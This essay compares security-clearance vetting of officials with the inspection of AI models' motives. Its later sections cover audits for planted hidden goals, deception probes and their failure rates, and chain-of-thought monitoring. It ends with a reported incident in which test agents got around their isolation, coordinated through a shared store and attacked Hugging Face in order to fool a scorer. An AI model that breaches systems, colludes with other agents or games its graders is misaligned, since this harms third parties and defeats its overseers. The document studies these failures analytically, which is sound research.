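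In June the Commission ruled against Oppenheimer by four votes to one, just before his consulting contract and clearance were due to expire. Strauss and two colleagues dropped the complaint about the hydrogen bomb but found "fundamental defects" in his character. They listed several false or misleading statements, including his 1943 story, and wrote that they still could not tell which version of it was true. They also objected that he had kept seeing Chevalier, most recently in Paris in December 1953. Thomas Murray, the fourth commissioner in the majority, called Oppenheimer disloyal, meaning that he had not submitted to the security system.

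Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the Commission, thought the sole question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident. Investigators had watched him for eleven years and found no sign that he had ever revealed any. Smyth argued that the episodes looked sinister only to someone who began by suspecting him, and that they took up a tiny part of a long public career.

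Smyth predicted that Oppenheimer would keep the country's secrets, and he had unusually good evidence. The majority's opinion reads more like a judgment of Oppenheimer's past conduct. It has some force because lying to a security officer is serious, and a less famous employee who had done it would probably have lost his clearance in 1943. The 1947 commissioners may have been too lenient. But the majority did not explain why a man who had kept the country's greatest secrets for a decade was likely to give them away now.

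In the case of John Peters, the Yale professor, two loyalty boards read the same record and disagreed. In Oppenheimer's case, Strauss changed his own judgment. There was a little new evidence in 1954, such as the Paris visit and Oppenheimer's admissions under oath, but political feeling about communism had also hardened, and Strauss had acquired a personal grievance.

In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against J. Robert Oppenheimer because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules in reaching it. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance. Historians who have studied notes from Soviet intelligence archives have generally concluded that he was not a spy, though some think he belonged to the Communist Party until about 1942. If he was not a spy, Smyth was right to predict that he would not endanger security.

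### People whom nobody charged

Vetting also changed the behaviour of people who never faced a charge. In 1952 the social psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook published interviews with federal employees, mostly professional staff in Washington. Many had become careful about what they discussed, which magazines they subscribed to and which groups they joined. Some avoided subjects such as racial equality or whether the United Nations should admit communist China, because they thought an opinion might look suspicious in a file.

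Jahoda and Cook called their study exploratory, and its sample was too small to show how common this caution was. People who are afraid may also refuse an interview or play down their fear. But the employees were right about how the boards reasoned. Dorothy Bailey's board, for example, had asked for her views on segregating blood by race, and the safest answer was that she had none.

This kind of caution made the files less useful. Trained spies have even more reason than loyal employees to avoid voicing the opinions and forming the friendships that boards look for. If both groups avoid them, the people who go on speaking freely are mostly stubborn or naive, so these signs don't become better evidence of disloyalty just because they are rarer among loyal people.

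Adkins describes gay men and lesbians who never applied for federal jobs, or who turned down promotions because a more prominent post would bring closer scrutiny. Nobody could count them, and dismissal statistics don't include them. Some employees resigned before an agency reached a decision.

The State Department lost much of its expertise on China in this way. John Stewart Service was the best known of the specialists it lost. John Carter Vincent had to retire in 1953 after the Loyalty Review Board found his loyalty in doubt. O. Edmund Clubb won his case but resigned because the department offered him only a minor post. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed John Paton Davies for poor judgement and unreliability, not for disloyalty. During the Second World War, several of them had reported that the Chinese communists were strong and might win, which they did in 1949.

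James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later argued that these losses left the government short of people who could have challenged its assumptions about Vietnam. His argument is plausible but hard to test. Presidents often ignore the experts they have, and the remaining officials, however much they knew about Asia, may have been cautious because of what had happened to their colleagues. Diplomats did learn from the dismissals that an accurate but unwelcome report could later count against them.

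### Why the errors stayed hidden

The government took decades to correct these mistakes, mainly because a refused person never gets the chance to show that the refusal was wrong. A mistaken refusal can look like a success because no secrets go missing, just as none would if the agency had kept out a spy.

Other institutions can get around this problem. A bank can test whether its lending rules are too strict by lending to a few applicants it would normally turn down and seeing how many repay, because it can afford some defaults. No security agency will give secrets to a random sample of people it distrusts, so it never learns how many of them it could have trusted.

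GAO's auditors found that nobody kept a central record of people who believed they had lost a clearance because of their sexuality. To find cases, the auditors had to ask more than 30 gay and lesbian publications to print an appeal, and contact lawyers and campaign groups. They identified 25 cases, and acknowledged that some people would not want to come forward. The Defense Department had revoked some clearances because the holder had concealed being gay, so a count by stated reason would have put those cases under dishonesty.

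Few victims could complain publicly. A gay employee who contested a dismissal in the 1950s had to reveal publicly that he was gay, and any arrest record that came out might have made it harder for him to find another job. Adkins observes that the lack of public hearings probably prevented more suicides, but it also kept the public from seeing the victims as individuals. Employees accused of communism often could not see their files. Wen Ho Lee's treatment was closely scrutinized largely because prosecutors had to defend it to a judge.

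Officials counted each removal as a success. Investigators searching for communists found few, but they found gay employees easily, and Adkins thinks this encouraged them to continue. Hoey's subcommittee treated the rise in removals as proof that agencies had previously been negligent. It recommended that dismissed employees be able to appeal to someone outside their agency, because no such appeal existed. But in the U.S. Senate's *Interim Report on Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950), the subcommittee also wrote that in cases of doubt officials should err "on the side of caution", by which it meant dismissal.

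Secrecy also shielded the Redl story from scrutiny. According to Beer, the Austro-Hungarian army's papers on the case lay for decades in a sealed and deliberately disguised bundle in the Austrian State Archives, apparently to protect the army's reputation. A researcher found them by chance in the mid-1990s, at about the time American agencies stopped refusing clearances because of the theory that Redl's case had supported.

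## Who reviews the decision, and who can override it

Hoey's subcommittee wanted dismissed gay employees to be able to appeal to someone outside their own agency. Most people who lose an American clearance can now appeal, but the person who hears the appeal nearly always works for the department that took the clearance away. Contractors' employees have the strongest rights, because an engineer won his case in 1959.

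### The right to a hearing

William Greene was a senior executive at a company that built equipment for the Navy. Officials distrusted him because of his former wife's left-wing friends and his own meetings with Soviet officials, which he said had been about business. A review board cleared him in 1952, but in April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode the board without giving him another hearing. Greene couldn't do his job without a clearance, so he lost the job and ended up as a draughtsman on a fraction of his old salary.

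At Greene's earlier hearings the government had called no witnesses and relied, as it had in Dorothy Bailey's case, on reports from people he never saw. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court sided with him by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government injures someone based on disputed facts, it ordinarily has to show that person the evidence and let them question their accusers. He held that neither the President nor Congress had clearly authorised the Defense Department to skip these steps, but did not say whether the Constitution required them in clearance cases. The one dissenter was Tom Clark, who as Attorney General had urged Truman to begin the loyalty programme.

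In 1960 Eisenhower responded with an order that still governs these cases. It entitles a contractor's employee to written reasons, a hearing, and the chance to cross-examine people whose statements the government uses on a disputed point. It makes an exception for informants whose identity the government has to protect, and it lets the head of a department personally refuse a clearance without a hearing if national security requires it. An administrative judge in the Defense Department now hears these cases and writes a decision, which the department publishes without the employee's name. Either side can appeal to a board in the same department.

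Civil servants have fewer protections than contractors' employees, who may be able to question their accusers. Under Clinton's 1995 order, an agency must explain its refusal in writing, show the employee the documents behind it as far as security allows, and let them reply and appear in person. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the agency head appoints the panel, and the order gives no right to cross-examine witnesses. The agency head can also withhold any of these steps by certifying that providing it would damage national security.

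The difference comes from how judges saw the two kinds of job. Greene had lost a private career, which the Court thought the government should not destroy casually. In Bailey's case, Judge Prettyman had reasoned that a government post was not the employee's property.

### Why courts leave the decision alone

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) blocks most court challenges by employees who lose at the agency. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

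The Supreme Court ruled that the Board could check whether the Navy had really refused a clearance and whether the job needed one, but not whether the refusal was right. As the National Law Review explains, the Court described a clearance decision as a predictive judgement about whether someone might compromise secrets. It held that such judgements belong to the agency with the necessary expertise, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and that an outside body could not determine what margin of error was acceptable.

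The point about the margin of error seems to be the best argument for the ruling. Adjudicators who agree about the size of a risk, as Hall and Ortiz might have, can still disagree about whether to accept it. That depends on what the secrets are worth, and the officials who will have to answer for a leak have a better claim to decide than a judge who won't. A trial could also force an agency to reveal how it found out about someone. And judges would see only the people agencies had refused, never the spies agencies had cleared, so they would probably drift towards leniency, just as agencies drift towards strictness.

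The argument from expertise is weaker. Adjudicators may be good at forecasting, but the 2009 review found no study that had tested whether they are. If their forecasts are little better than guesses, a judge can't improve on them, but an adjudicator could also easily disguise a grudge as a forecast.

The argument also does not cover questions about the past, such as whether an official revoked a clearance out of spite. Courts regularly judge employers' motives in discrimination cases, and they handle classified evidence in spy trials. In June 1988, four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed pursue his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them.

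Since then judges have often decided that they couldn't rule on a claim without second-guessing a security judgement. The National Law Review describes several such cases. The CIA stopped processing Nathan Mowery for a post after a psychological evaluation, and he alleged religious discrimination. The agency said it had never formally refused him a clearance, but in 2022 a federal appeals court treated the evaluation as the same kind of prediction as a clearance decision and would not hear his claim. In 2024 another court applied *Egan* to a private company, Raytheon, which had dismissed an employee who said he had raised concerns about its work for the Navy. One judge dissented, arguing that the doctrine should not protect a contractor accused of retaliation.

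Dored Shiba's case goes furthest, because the government never denied him a clearance. An immigration agency offered him a job that required one, let his investigation stall for a year and then withdrew the offer. He said this was retaliation for his earlier complaints about disability discrimination. In 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it could not examine the agency's reasons. An official may therefore be able to keep someone out of such a job without writing a decision.

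The doctrine has limits. Also in 2026, a court let a guard at a nuclear site challenge the loss of his medical fitness certificate, because judging his physical fitness for the job did not involve predicting whether he would protect secrets. Courts can also make agencies follow their own rules. A divided appeals panel affirmed an order that the CIA and ODNI must let officers they fired over diversity assignments appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The order does not reinstate the officers.

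### An analyst's opinion about an election

Kelli-Ann Reilly had been a financial analyst at the FBI for 26 years and had passed several security reviews. After the 2020 presidential election she told her supervisor that it had "involved irregularities" and that the courts might lawfully overturn it. Within a month the FBI suspended her clearance and put her on unpaid leave.

These facts come from her complaint, as the judge summarised it in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* quotes at length. The FBI's explanation was that she had repeated baseless conspiracy theories associated with possibly violent or criminal organisations, which might make her vulnerable to manipulation. Its investigators asked for her views on the election, the origin of Covid-19, whether masks worked, and Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2021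 it revoked her clearance after concluding that she was "delusional". She took early retirement and sued, saying that the FBI had punished her for supporting Donald Trump, or seeming to. The FBI denies that politics played any part.

Like the old theory about gay employees, the FBI's theory starts from a fact about a person, infers a weakness and predicts a betrayal. It wasn't absurd that winter, when a crowd who shared her belief about the election attacked the Capitol. But millions of Americans shared that belief and committed no violence, and it is hard to see how her opinion of masks was relevant to her handling of financial records.

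In June 2026 Kyle Dudek, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed the case. He called the allegation that the FBI had turned vetting into political screening "profoundly troubling", but he was bound by a 2003 ruling of the regional appeals court that extends *Egan* to the opening stages of an investigation. He held that no court could examine the FBI's reasons, which would have been necessary to decide whether the inquiry was a sham. He acknowledged that some other courts read *Egan* more narrowly and let constitutional claims proceed, and said Congress could change the rule.

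So nobody has determined whether the FBI punished Reilly for her politics. The law favored neither political party. The FBI suspended her under Trump and revoked her clearance under President Biden. Trump was president again when the judge ruled, and his Justice Department was among the defendants.

### Revocation by announcement

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 public letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. He accused them of interfering in that year's election. A March 2025 order named 15 people, including Joe Biden, his former deputy attorney general Lisa Monaco, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump. The stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest" (Associated Press, 2026). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National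 Intelligence, published 37 more names. Some of these people had worked on the finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election on Trump's behalf.

The government can make a reasonable general case for this. Someone who has left office rarely needs secrets, and access is a privilege that a president controls. Biden also stopped Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021, citing Trump's erratic behaviour. But a rule that former officials don't need access would apply to all of them, whereas these lists named particular people, many of whom had opposed or investigated the President. "No longer in the national interest" also leaves nothing to check, because it states no fact about the person and makes no prediction.

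Losing access probably had little effect on a former president, but it made work much harder for Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who needs a clearance to read the files of the intelligence officers and whistleblowers he represents. He was one of the lawyers for the official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid sued, calling the revocation retribution for representing clients against the government. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali, of the federal court in Washington, barred the government from applying the March order to him, and Military Times reports that he had full access again in January.

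The ruling was preliminary, and it left agencies free to revoke Zaid's clearance for other reasons through their usual process. Judge Ali could avoid applying *Egan* because no adjudicator had assessed Zaid through that process, so there was no prediction to second-guess. Reilly's complaint was at least as serious, but the FBI had interviewed her, written findings and cited guidelines. A government that wants to punish a critic is therefore safer from the courts if it compiles a file first.

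Frank Kendall's dispute differs from the others because the government accuses him of a specific act. Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force under Biden, had criticised Trump in print. In the summer of 2026, newspapers quoted his worries about how quickly the Air Force had prepared a jet donated by Qatar to serve as Air Force One. On 7 August, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced on social media that Kendall had lost his access because he had disclosed classified information about the aircraft to a media outlet.

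Kendall denies it and says he will sue, with Zaid as his lawyer. Zaid says the Pentagon has not identified the information and has communicated only through the post. A contractor's employee would normally get a Statement of Reasons and a chance to answer it before losing a clearance. The Pentagon referred Military Times to Parnell's post and declined to comment further.

If Kendall did what Parnell says, the revocation is right, whatever the Pentagon thinks of his opinions. But the accusation concerns a past act, so *Egan*'s reasoning about forecasts fits it badly. A court, or an inspector with a clearance, could compare the newspaper articles with the classified record and see whether he had revealed anything. Zaid said the lawsuit would include other people who had lost clearances since January 2025. Much may depend on whether a judge sees their cases as like Zaid's own or like Reilly's.

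### Asking about loyalty directly

Officials can hide a political test in a clearance decision, but in May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, introduced one openly for ordinary career jobs. Its new hiring plan added an essay question about how candidates would further the President's orders and priorities if hired. Applicants also had to pick one or two orders or policies that mattered to them. More than 70,000 job postings carried the question, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from the lawyers who challenged it.

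The essay was about which of the President's policies an applicant valued, and a good food inspector may value none of them. A defender could say that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that he is entitled to staff who will help. That is fair for political appointees, but civil servants owe him help in the sense of following lawful instructions, which they can do without valuing his policies.

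It was also a poor test of loyalty, because anyone who wants a job can write a few paragraphs praising an executive order. It put off applicants who disliked pretending, whom an employer should want.

On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole, in Massachusetts, ordered agencies to stop using the "loyalty question" in job applications while the unions' lawsuit continues. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports that he thought the unions were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in applicants' political beliefs. O'Toole could examine the government's purpose because the question was on a hiring form. Judge Dudek could not examine why FBI investigators had asked Reilly about her political opinions, because they asked during a clearance investigation.

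Polygraphs are harder for outsiders to examine, and agencies can put political questions in a security test. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the FBI all said they were using polygraphs, or might use them, to find staff who had leaked to reporters. Looking for whoever leaked classified material is ordinary security work. But in July 2025 the New York Times reported that the FBI had also asked senior employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel, and had tested staff to learn who told the press that he had asked for a service weapon. The story about the weapon might have embarrassed Patel, but it is hard to see how it endangered the country.

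The test is nearly useless for finding spies because spies are rare, but it might be quite good at finding people who have complained about the director, which is probably far more common. If half the senior staff had complained, most of those who failed the test would be people who had done so.

### A clearance granted against advice

The cases so far concern people who lost access or risked being refused it. A government can use the same discretion to grant access. The best-documented example is British, because Parliament forced the government to publish papers that would normally have stayed secret for decades.

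In December 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer chose Peter Mandelson, a veteran Labour politician, as ambassador to Washington. Officials had already written a due diligence report from public sources. According to *In Westminster, all eyes are on Olly Robbins* (Rea, 2026), the report flagged Mandelson's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, his business links with Russia and China, and his past resignations from the cabinet. Starmer announced the appointment on 20 December, before any security vetting, although the head of the civil service had advised him to get the clearance first.

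Much of the account of what followed comes from Sir Olly Robbins, who became the Foreign Office's top official on 20 January 2025. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that the Cabinet Office had at first seen no need to vet Mandelson because he was already a member of the House of Lords and a Privy Counsellor, but the Foreign Office insisted on vetting him. By the time Robbins arrived, the King had approved the appointment and the United States had accepted it. Mandelson already had a pass to the building and occasionally received briefings at higher levels of secrecy.

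On 28 January UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the agency that carries out the checks, recommended that the Foreign Office refuse Mandelson developed vetting, the clearance that all British diplomats need. The next day Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's head of security, briefed Robbins in person, and they agreed to grant the clearance with measures to manage the risks. Starmer sacked Mandelson in September 2025, after emails showed how close he had been to Epstein. The public first learned of UKSV's recommendation in April 2026, from the Guardian, and Starmer sacked Robbins within hours.

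The two men's accounts differ on these points:

| | Starmer's government | Robbins |
|---|---|---|
| UKSV's advice | A specific recommendation to refuse | Colleagues told him that the case was borderline and that UKSV was "leaning against" |
| Whose decision it was | Foreign Office officials granted clearance against the advice | The Foreign Office always decides, and UKSV only recommends |
| Whether to tell ministers | They should have known, and none did until April 2026 | Vetting findings are confidential, and telling ministers would have broken the rules |
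| Pressure from the Prime Minister's office | Starmer denied that there was any to approve Mandelson | Frequent calls asking when, never whether, though he says they did not affect the decision |

The documents support the government's account of how strong UKSV's advice was. UKSV's standard form has a green box, an amber one for approval despite valid concerns, and a red one for refusal. An MP told Robbins that UKSV had ticked the red box. UKSV could have ticked amber if the case had been borderline. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), by Robbins's successor, confirms that UKSV's report called the case one of "high concern". Robbins said he had never seen the form, and that in all his years in government he had read no UKSV documents except those he had filled in himself.

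According to the same letter, the Foreign Office's own security staff made the final decisions on clearance, which supports Robbins on whose decision it was. So UKSV had not refused Mandelson clearance, and the word "override" is a little unfair. Robbins challenged his dismissal in court, arguing that Starmer had no legal power to sack him and had followed no fair procedure. The government settled in October 2026, for a six-figure sum according to the headline of LBC's *Ex-top civil servant Olly Robbins wins 'six-figure' settlement*. The settlement doesn't show who was right, and the government declined to explain it in UK Parliament's *Olly Robbins* (2026).

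It is harder to tell whether the pressure affected the decision. Robbins admitted that refusing would have caused "a very, very difficult problem" for the Prime Minister, but insisted that he had put this out of his mind. He may well have done so, but the MPs had to judge his motive much as an adjudicator judges an applicant's, from phone calls, timing and gaps in the paperwork. He had made no note of his reasons. When ordinary diplomats appealed against losing their clearances, he said, he sometimes studied the papers into the small hours, but for Mandelson he relied on a conversation.

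The MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee published their findings on 9 July in *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States* (2026). They called the record-keeping appalling, found no audit trail of the decision and "no evidence" of what the measures to manage the risks had been, and concluded that officials had failed to meet the Civil Service Code. According to The Straits Times' *Mandelson appointment as US envoy 'disastrous' for Britain*, the committee said that the Prime Minister's office had essentially forced the appointment on the Foreign Office.

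Robbins had told the committee that the measures were recorded in a secure system, but the government has not explained them. When an MP asked whether the clearance carried restrictions, ministers replied that they did not comment on individual personnel matters (UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026)). A third volume of papers followed on 26 November, after the police agreed to the release of the documents they had asked the government to hold back. It showed that officials had worried about Mandelson's stake in Global Counsel, a consultancy he had helped to found, whose clients included TikTok and the American software company Palantir. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), Thornberry, who chairs the committee, asked which meetings Mandelson had been kept out of and why he could hold unrecorded meetings with Palantir.

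None of this proves UKSV's forecast was right. Mandelson lost his post because of Epstein, and Robbins said the risks UKSV had identified were not about Epstein. A newly released email may explain why. In September 2025 Collard wrote that vetting looks mainly at close contacts of recent years and is not meant as a "retrospective on someone's whole life" (LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting*). Police arrested Mandelson in February 2026 on suspicion of misconduct in public office. He denies wrongdoing, and by late November he had not been charged (Taylor, in *More Peter Mandelson files expected to be published by Government*).

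For seven months, though, ministers used the clearance as a defence. Starmer said in February 2026 that independent vetting had cleared Mandelson for the role. His foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had told the committee in September 2025 that the vetting met the usual standard. In April 2026 she conceded to MPs that "the House was not given the full information" (Lewis 2026, *Foreign Affairs*). Outsiders heard that Mandelson had passed but could not see that the vetters had disagreed, so the secrecy that protects an applicant's private life also protected the people who had chosen him.

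### Why discretion works for friends and enemies alike

Reilly and Mandelson both depended on judgements that outsiders could not test. An official who wants to exclude somebody can always point to a doubt. An official who wants to admit somebody can reply that his department will manage the risk, and need not explain how. Neither has to lie about the facts in the file, so outsiders cannot tell from the stated reason whether the official is honest.

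Wrongful clearances are probably much harder to discover than wrongful refusals. A critic who loses access knows it, and can hire a lawyer or call a journalist. Someone whose patron got him cleared has no reason to complain, and his colleagues usually don't know. In America the issue came to light through a whistleblower, Tricia Newbold, who managed clearance decisions at the White House. In 2019 she told congressional staff that senior officials had overturned 25 refusals by her or her colleagues, some involving foreign influence or criminal conduct. Presidents can also skip the vetting. In January 2025 Trump granted six-month Top Secret clearances to incoming staff on a list from his lawyers before anyone had investigated them, citing a backlog of cases.

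Some remedies leave the forecast to the experts. The Foreign Affairs Committee wants vetting to come before any announcement, which would remove much of the pressure Robbins described. In its reply, the government agreed to share due diligence reports with the hiring department, but put off the recommendations on vetting until Sir Adrian Fulford had finished reviewing the system (Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026)). By late November the government had still not published his report.

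A reviewer with a clearance could also check the reasons without remaking the decision, by asking whether the official wrote them down at the time, whether they match the file, and whether other people with similar files got the same answer. Congress already provides a similar check for whistleblowers, who can take a retaliatory revocation to an inspector general. Extending it to critics and favourites would answer the strongest argument for *Egan*, because the reviewer would not be choosing how much risk to accept. It would not answer Robbins, who fears that applicants will confide less if more people may read what they say. He may be right, though investigators, adjudicators and managers already read it, and one more reader inside the system is a small addition.

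The committee's other proposal, to let MPs veto political appointments of ambassadors, is riskier because MPs belong to parties and would see no more of the vetting file than the public does. Like MPs, the Loyalty Review Board sat outside the agencies whose decisions it checked, and it overturned the most clearances in its final year, when public alarm about communism was high.

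## How inspection of AI motives compares

The MPs who questioned Olly Robbins could only infer from phone calls and missing notes whether pressure had swayed him. The developer of an AI model has more evidence, because a model is a file of numbers that the developer can copy, run again and examine while it works. But better access does not guarantee better judgements. If a model's motives mean the goals that explain its conduct, the record of vetting people provides six measures for comparing that vetting with the inspection of models.

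| Measure | Vetting people |
|---|---|
| Both error rates on known cases | Unknown for vetting as a whole. In the National Research Council's main example, a polygraph misses 20 percent of spies and fails 16 percent of loyal staff |
| Usefulness when bad cases are rare | In that example, one in 200 of those who fail is a spy |
| Validation against later behaviour | No known study has followed vetted people to see how they handled secrets |
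| Reliability when the subject knows about the examination | Ames and Montes passed polygraphs while they were spying |
| Time to notice a changed motive | Nearly nine years for Ames and 21 for Hanssen |
| Whether outsiders can contest the result | Contractors' employees get written reasons and a hearing, but courts rarely review the judgement itself |

### What inspectors examine

In a behavioural audit, an auditor talks to a model or gives it tasks in invented settings and looks for conduct its developer did not intend. This is the closest equivalent to a background investigation, except that the auditor can create a temptation instead of searching the past for one.

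Researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They record these while the model processes honest and dishonest examples, then fit a formula, called a probe, that gives the dishonest ones high scores. A score above a chosen cut-off raises an alarm. Like a polygraph, a probe looks for a pattern that tends to accompany lying.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another model can monitor this text, called the chain of thought. Vetting has no counterpart to this. Monitoring the text is a little like reading an official's diary, which helps only if she writes down her real plans. An alignment audit, a structured search for unwanted goals, may use all three kinds of evidence.

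### Error rates on planted goals

Herbig could study only spies who had been discovered. AI researchers can create known cases by training a model to have a bad goal, then check whether auditors who don't know the goal can find it.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published a test of whether human auditors could find a model's hidden goal. They had trained the model to conceal that its goal was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn high scores in training. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give an error rate, and auditors who have learned the answer cannot take the test again.

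Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit without remembering the last one. They built 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some were harmless, such as constant flattery, and one was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

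| Audit | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the best tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, where the target's training not to confess had less effect. It did not read the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on the models that resisted confession best.

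Reading internals sometimes made a large difference. Using conversation alone, the investigator found one model's planted bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. With a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features, the investigator found it in 8 of 16. In another case, a model was cheating on coding problems by writing the expected answers into its programs. The tool showed features about the format of programming contests, which were a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The CIA made a similar mistake in 1990, when it had a list of Ames's purchases but did not compare his deposits with his meetings.

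These figures cover only one of the two error rates. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the investigator would accuse a model without one, and an audit could count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. False accusations are a real danger because, under the tool that pushes activations towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Some innocent people also confessed falsely in the experiment with a fake polygraph chart.

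Research on probes comes closer to measuring both errors. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could tell deceptive arguments about factual questions from honest ones. The best probes, on models that reason at length before answering, were more than 90 percent accurate, while probes on the smallest models did no better than chance.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that some probes score above 0.96 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs. The Council doubted that a screening polygraph could reach 0.90. The same probes did badly, however, on text that differed in kind from their training examples. After Kumar retrained them on more varied writing styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. That repair works if researchers can guess how the text a probe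 is used on will vary.

A probe can also score high on the index and still perform poorly at the cut-offs an inspector would use. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), which looks for falsification by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), scored 0.979. With the cut-off set so that 2 percent of innocent steps raised an alarm, it caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. The probe also read the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what a Gemini model had done, so it measured something like a reader's reaction to a suspicious file rather than the suspect's own state.

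### An internal signal is still a proxy

A probe's score is only a proxy for the motive, even when the probe reads the suspect model's own activations. Fear can look like lying on a polygraph, and Kumar considered the similar possibility that a probe might respond to entropy (roughly, how uncertain a computation is) rather than to deception. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 separate patterns that encoded deception in a single model, so researchers cannot assume there is one "lying" signal to look for.

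A perfect lie detector would not identify the motive either. An agent that reports a failed test as a success may be trying to please the user, finish quickly, or hide something it did along the way. An inspector who knows only that the report was false is in much the same position as an adjudicator who knows only that the translator owes 30,000 dollars.

Planted goals may also differ from the ones that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their training method changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so their targets may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour emerged gradually and by accident. Mock crimes raised the same doubt about polygraph research. Finding planted goals shows that auditors' tools can work, but their success rate may not carry over to goals that nobody intended.

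### One million agent runs

Suppose a company runs AI agents a million times, and in ten of those runs the agent pursues a harmful goal. The company's detector catches 95 percent of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others, which makes it far better than the probe in *AgentDecept* or any polygraph. It will catch nine or ten of the bad runs and also flag about 10,000 of the others, so about one alarm in 1,050 is correct.

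That is worse than the polygraph's one in 200, although the detector is much more accurate, because bad runs are a hundred times rarer here than spies were in the Council's example. With the *AgentDecept* probe at its 1 percent setting, the company would catch about two of the ten. It would also get many more than 10,000 false alarms, because the 1 percent rate applies to each step in a run. If errors on different steps were independent, an innocent run of 50 steps would have about a 40 percent chance of raising an alarm. They probably aren't, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1 percent.

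An alarm about a run is much easier to deal with than one about an employee, because nobody's career depends on it and the company has a log of what the agent did. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, nine bad runs and 100 innocent ones would fail both, so about one in twelve of the runs flagged twice would be bad. But two AI monitors with similar training may make the same mistakes.

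The calculation also changes if the bad runs are connected. Spies on Herbig's list mostly acted separately, but copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choices. If 700 of 50,000 runs were bad, the same detector would catch 665 of them and raise 493 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be correct. The detector would be much more useful for noticing a mass failure, such as the one that occurred in July 2026, than a rare individual one.

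### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an outside attempt to establish why. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

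The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were taking a test and broke into a site that might hold the answers. Their written reasoning suggested that they hoped to find out how a scorer worked so that they could fool it. They thought the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. Judged by their conduct alone, they were probably stealing answers, but agents on the board had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings.

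METR used AI analysts to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Many agents evidently had more than one motive, as Herbig's spies often did.

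Conduct alone would not have revealed that the agents were acting on a mistaken belief. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, so an agent could have passed by submitting the string it had calculated. The reasoning also showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

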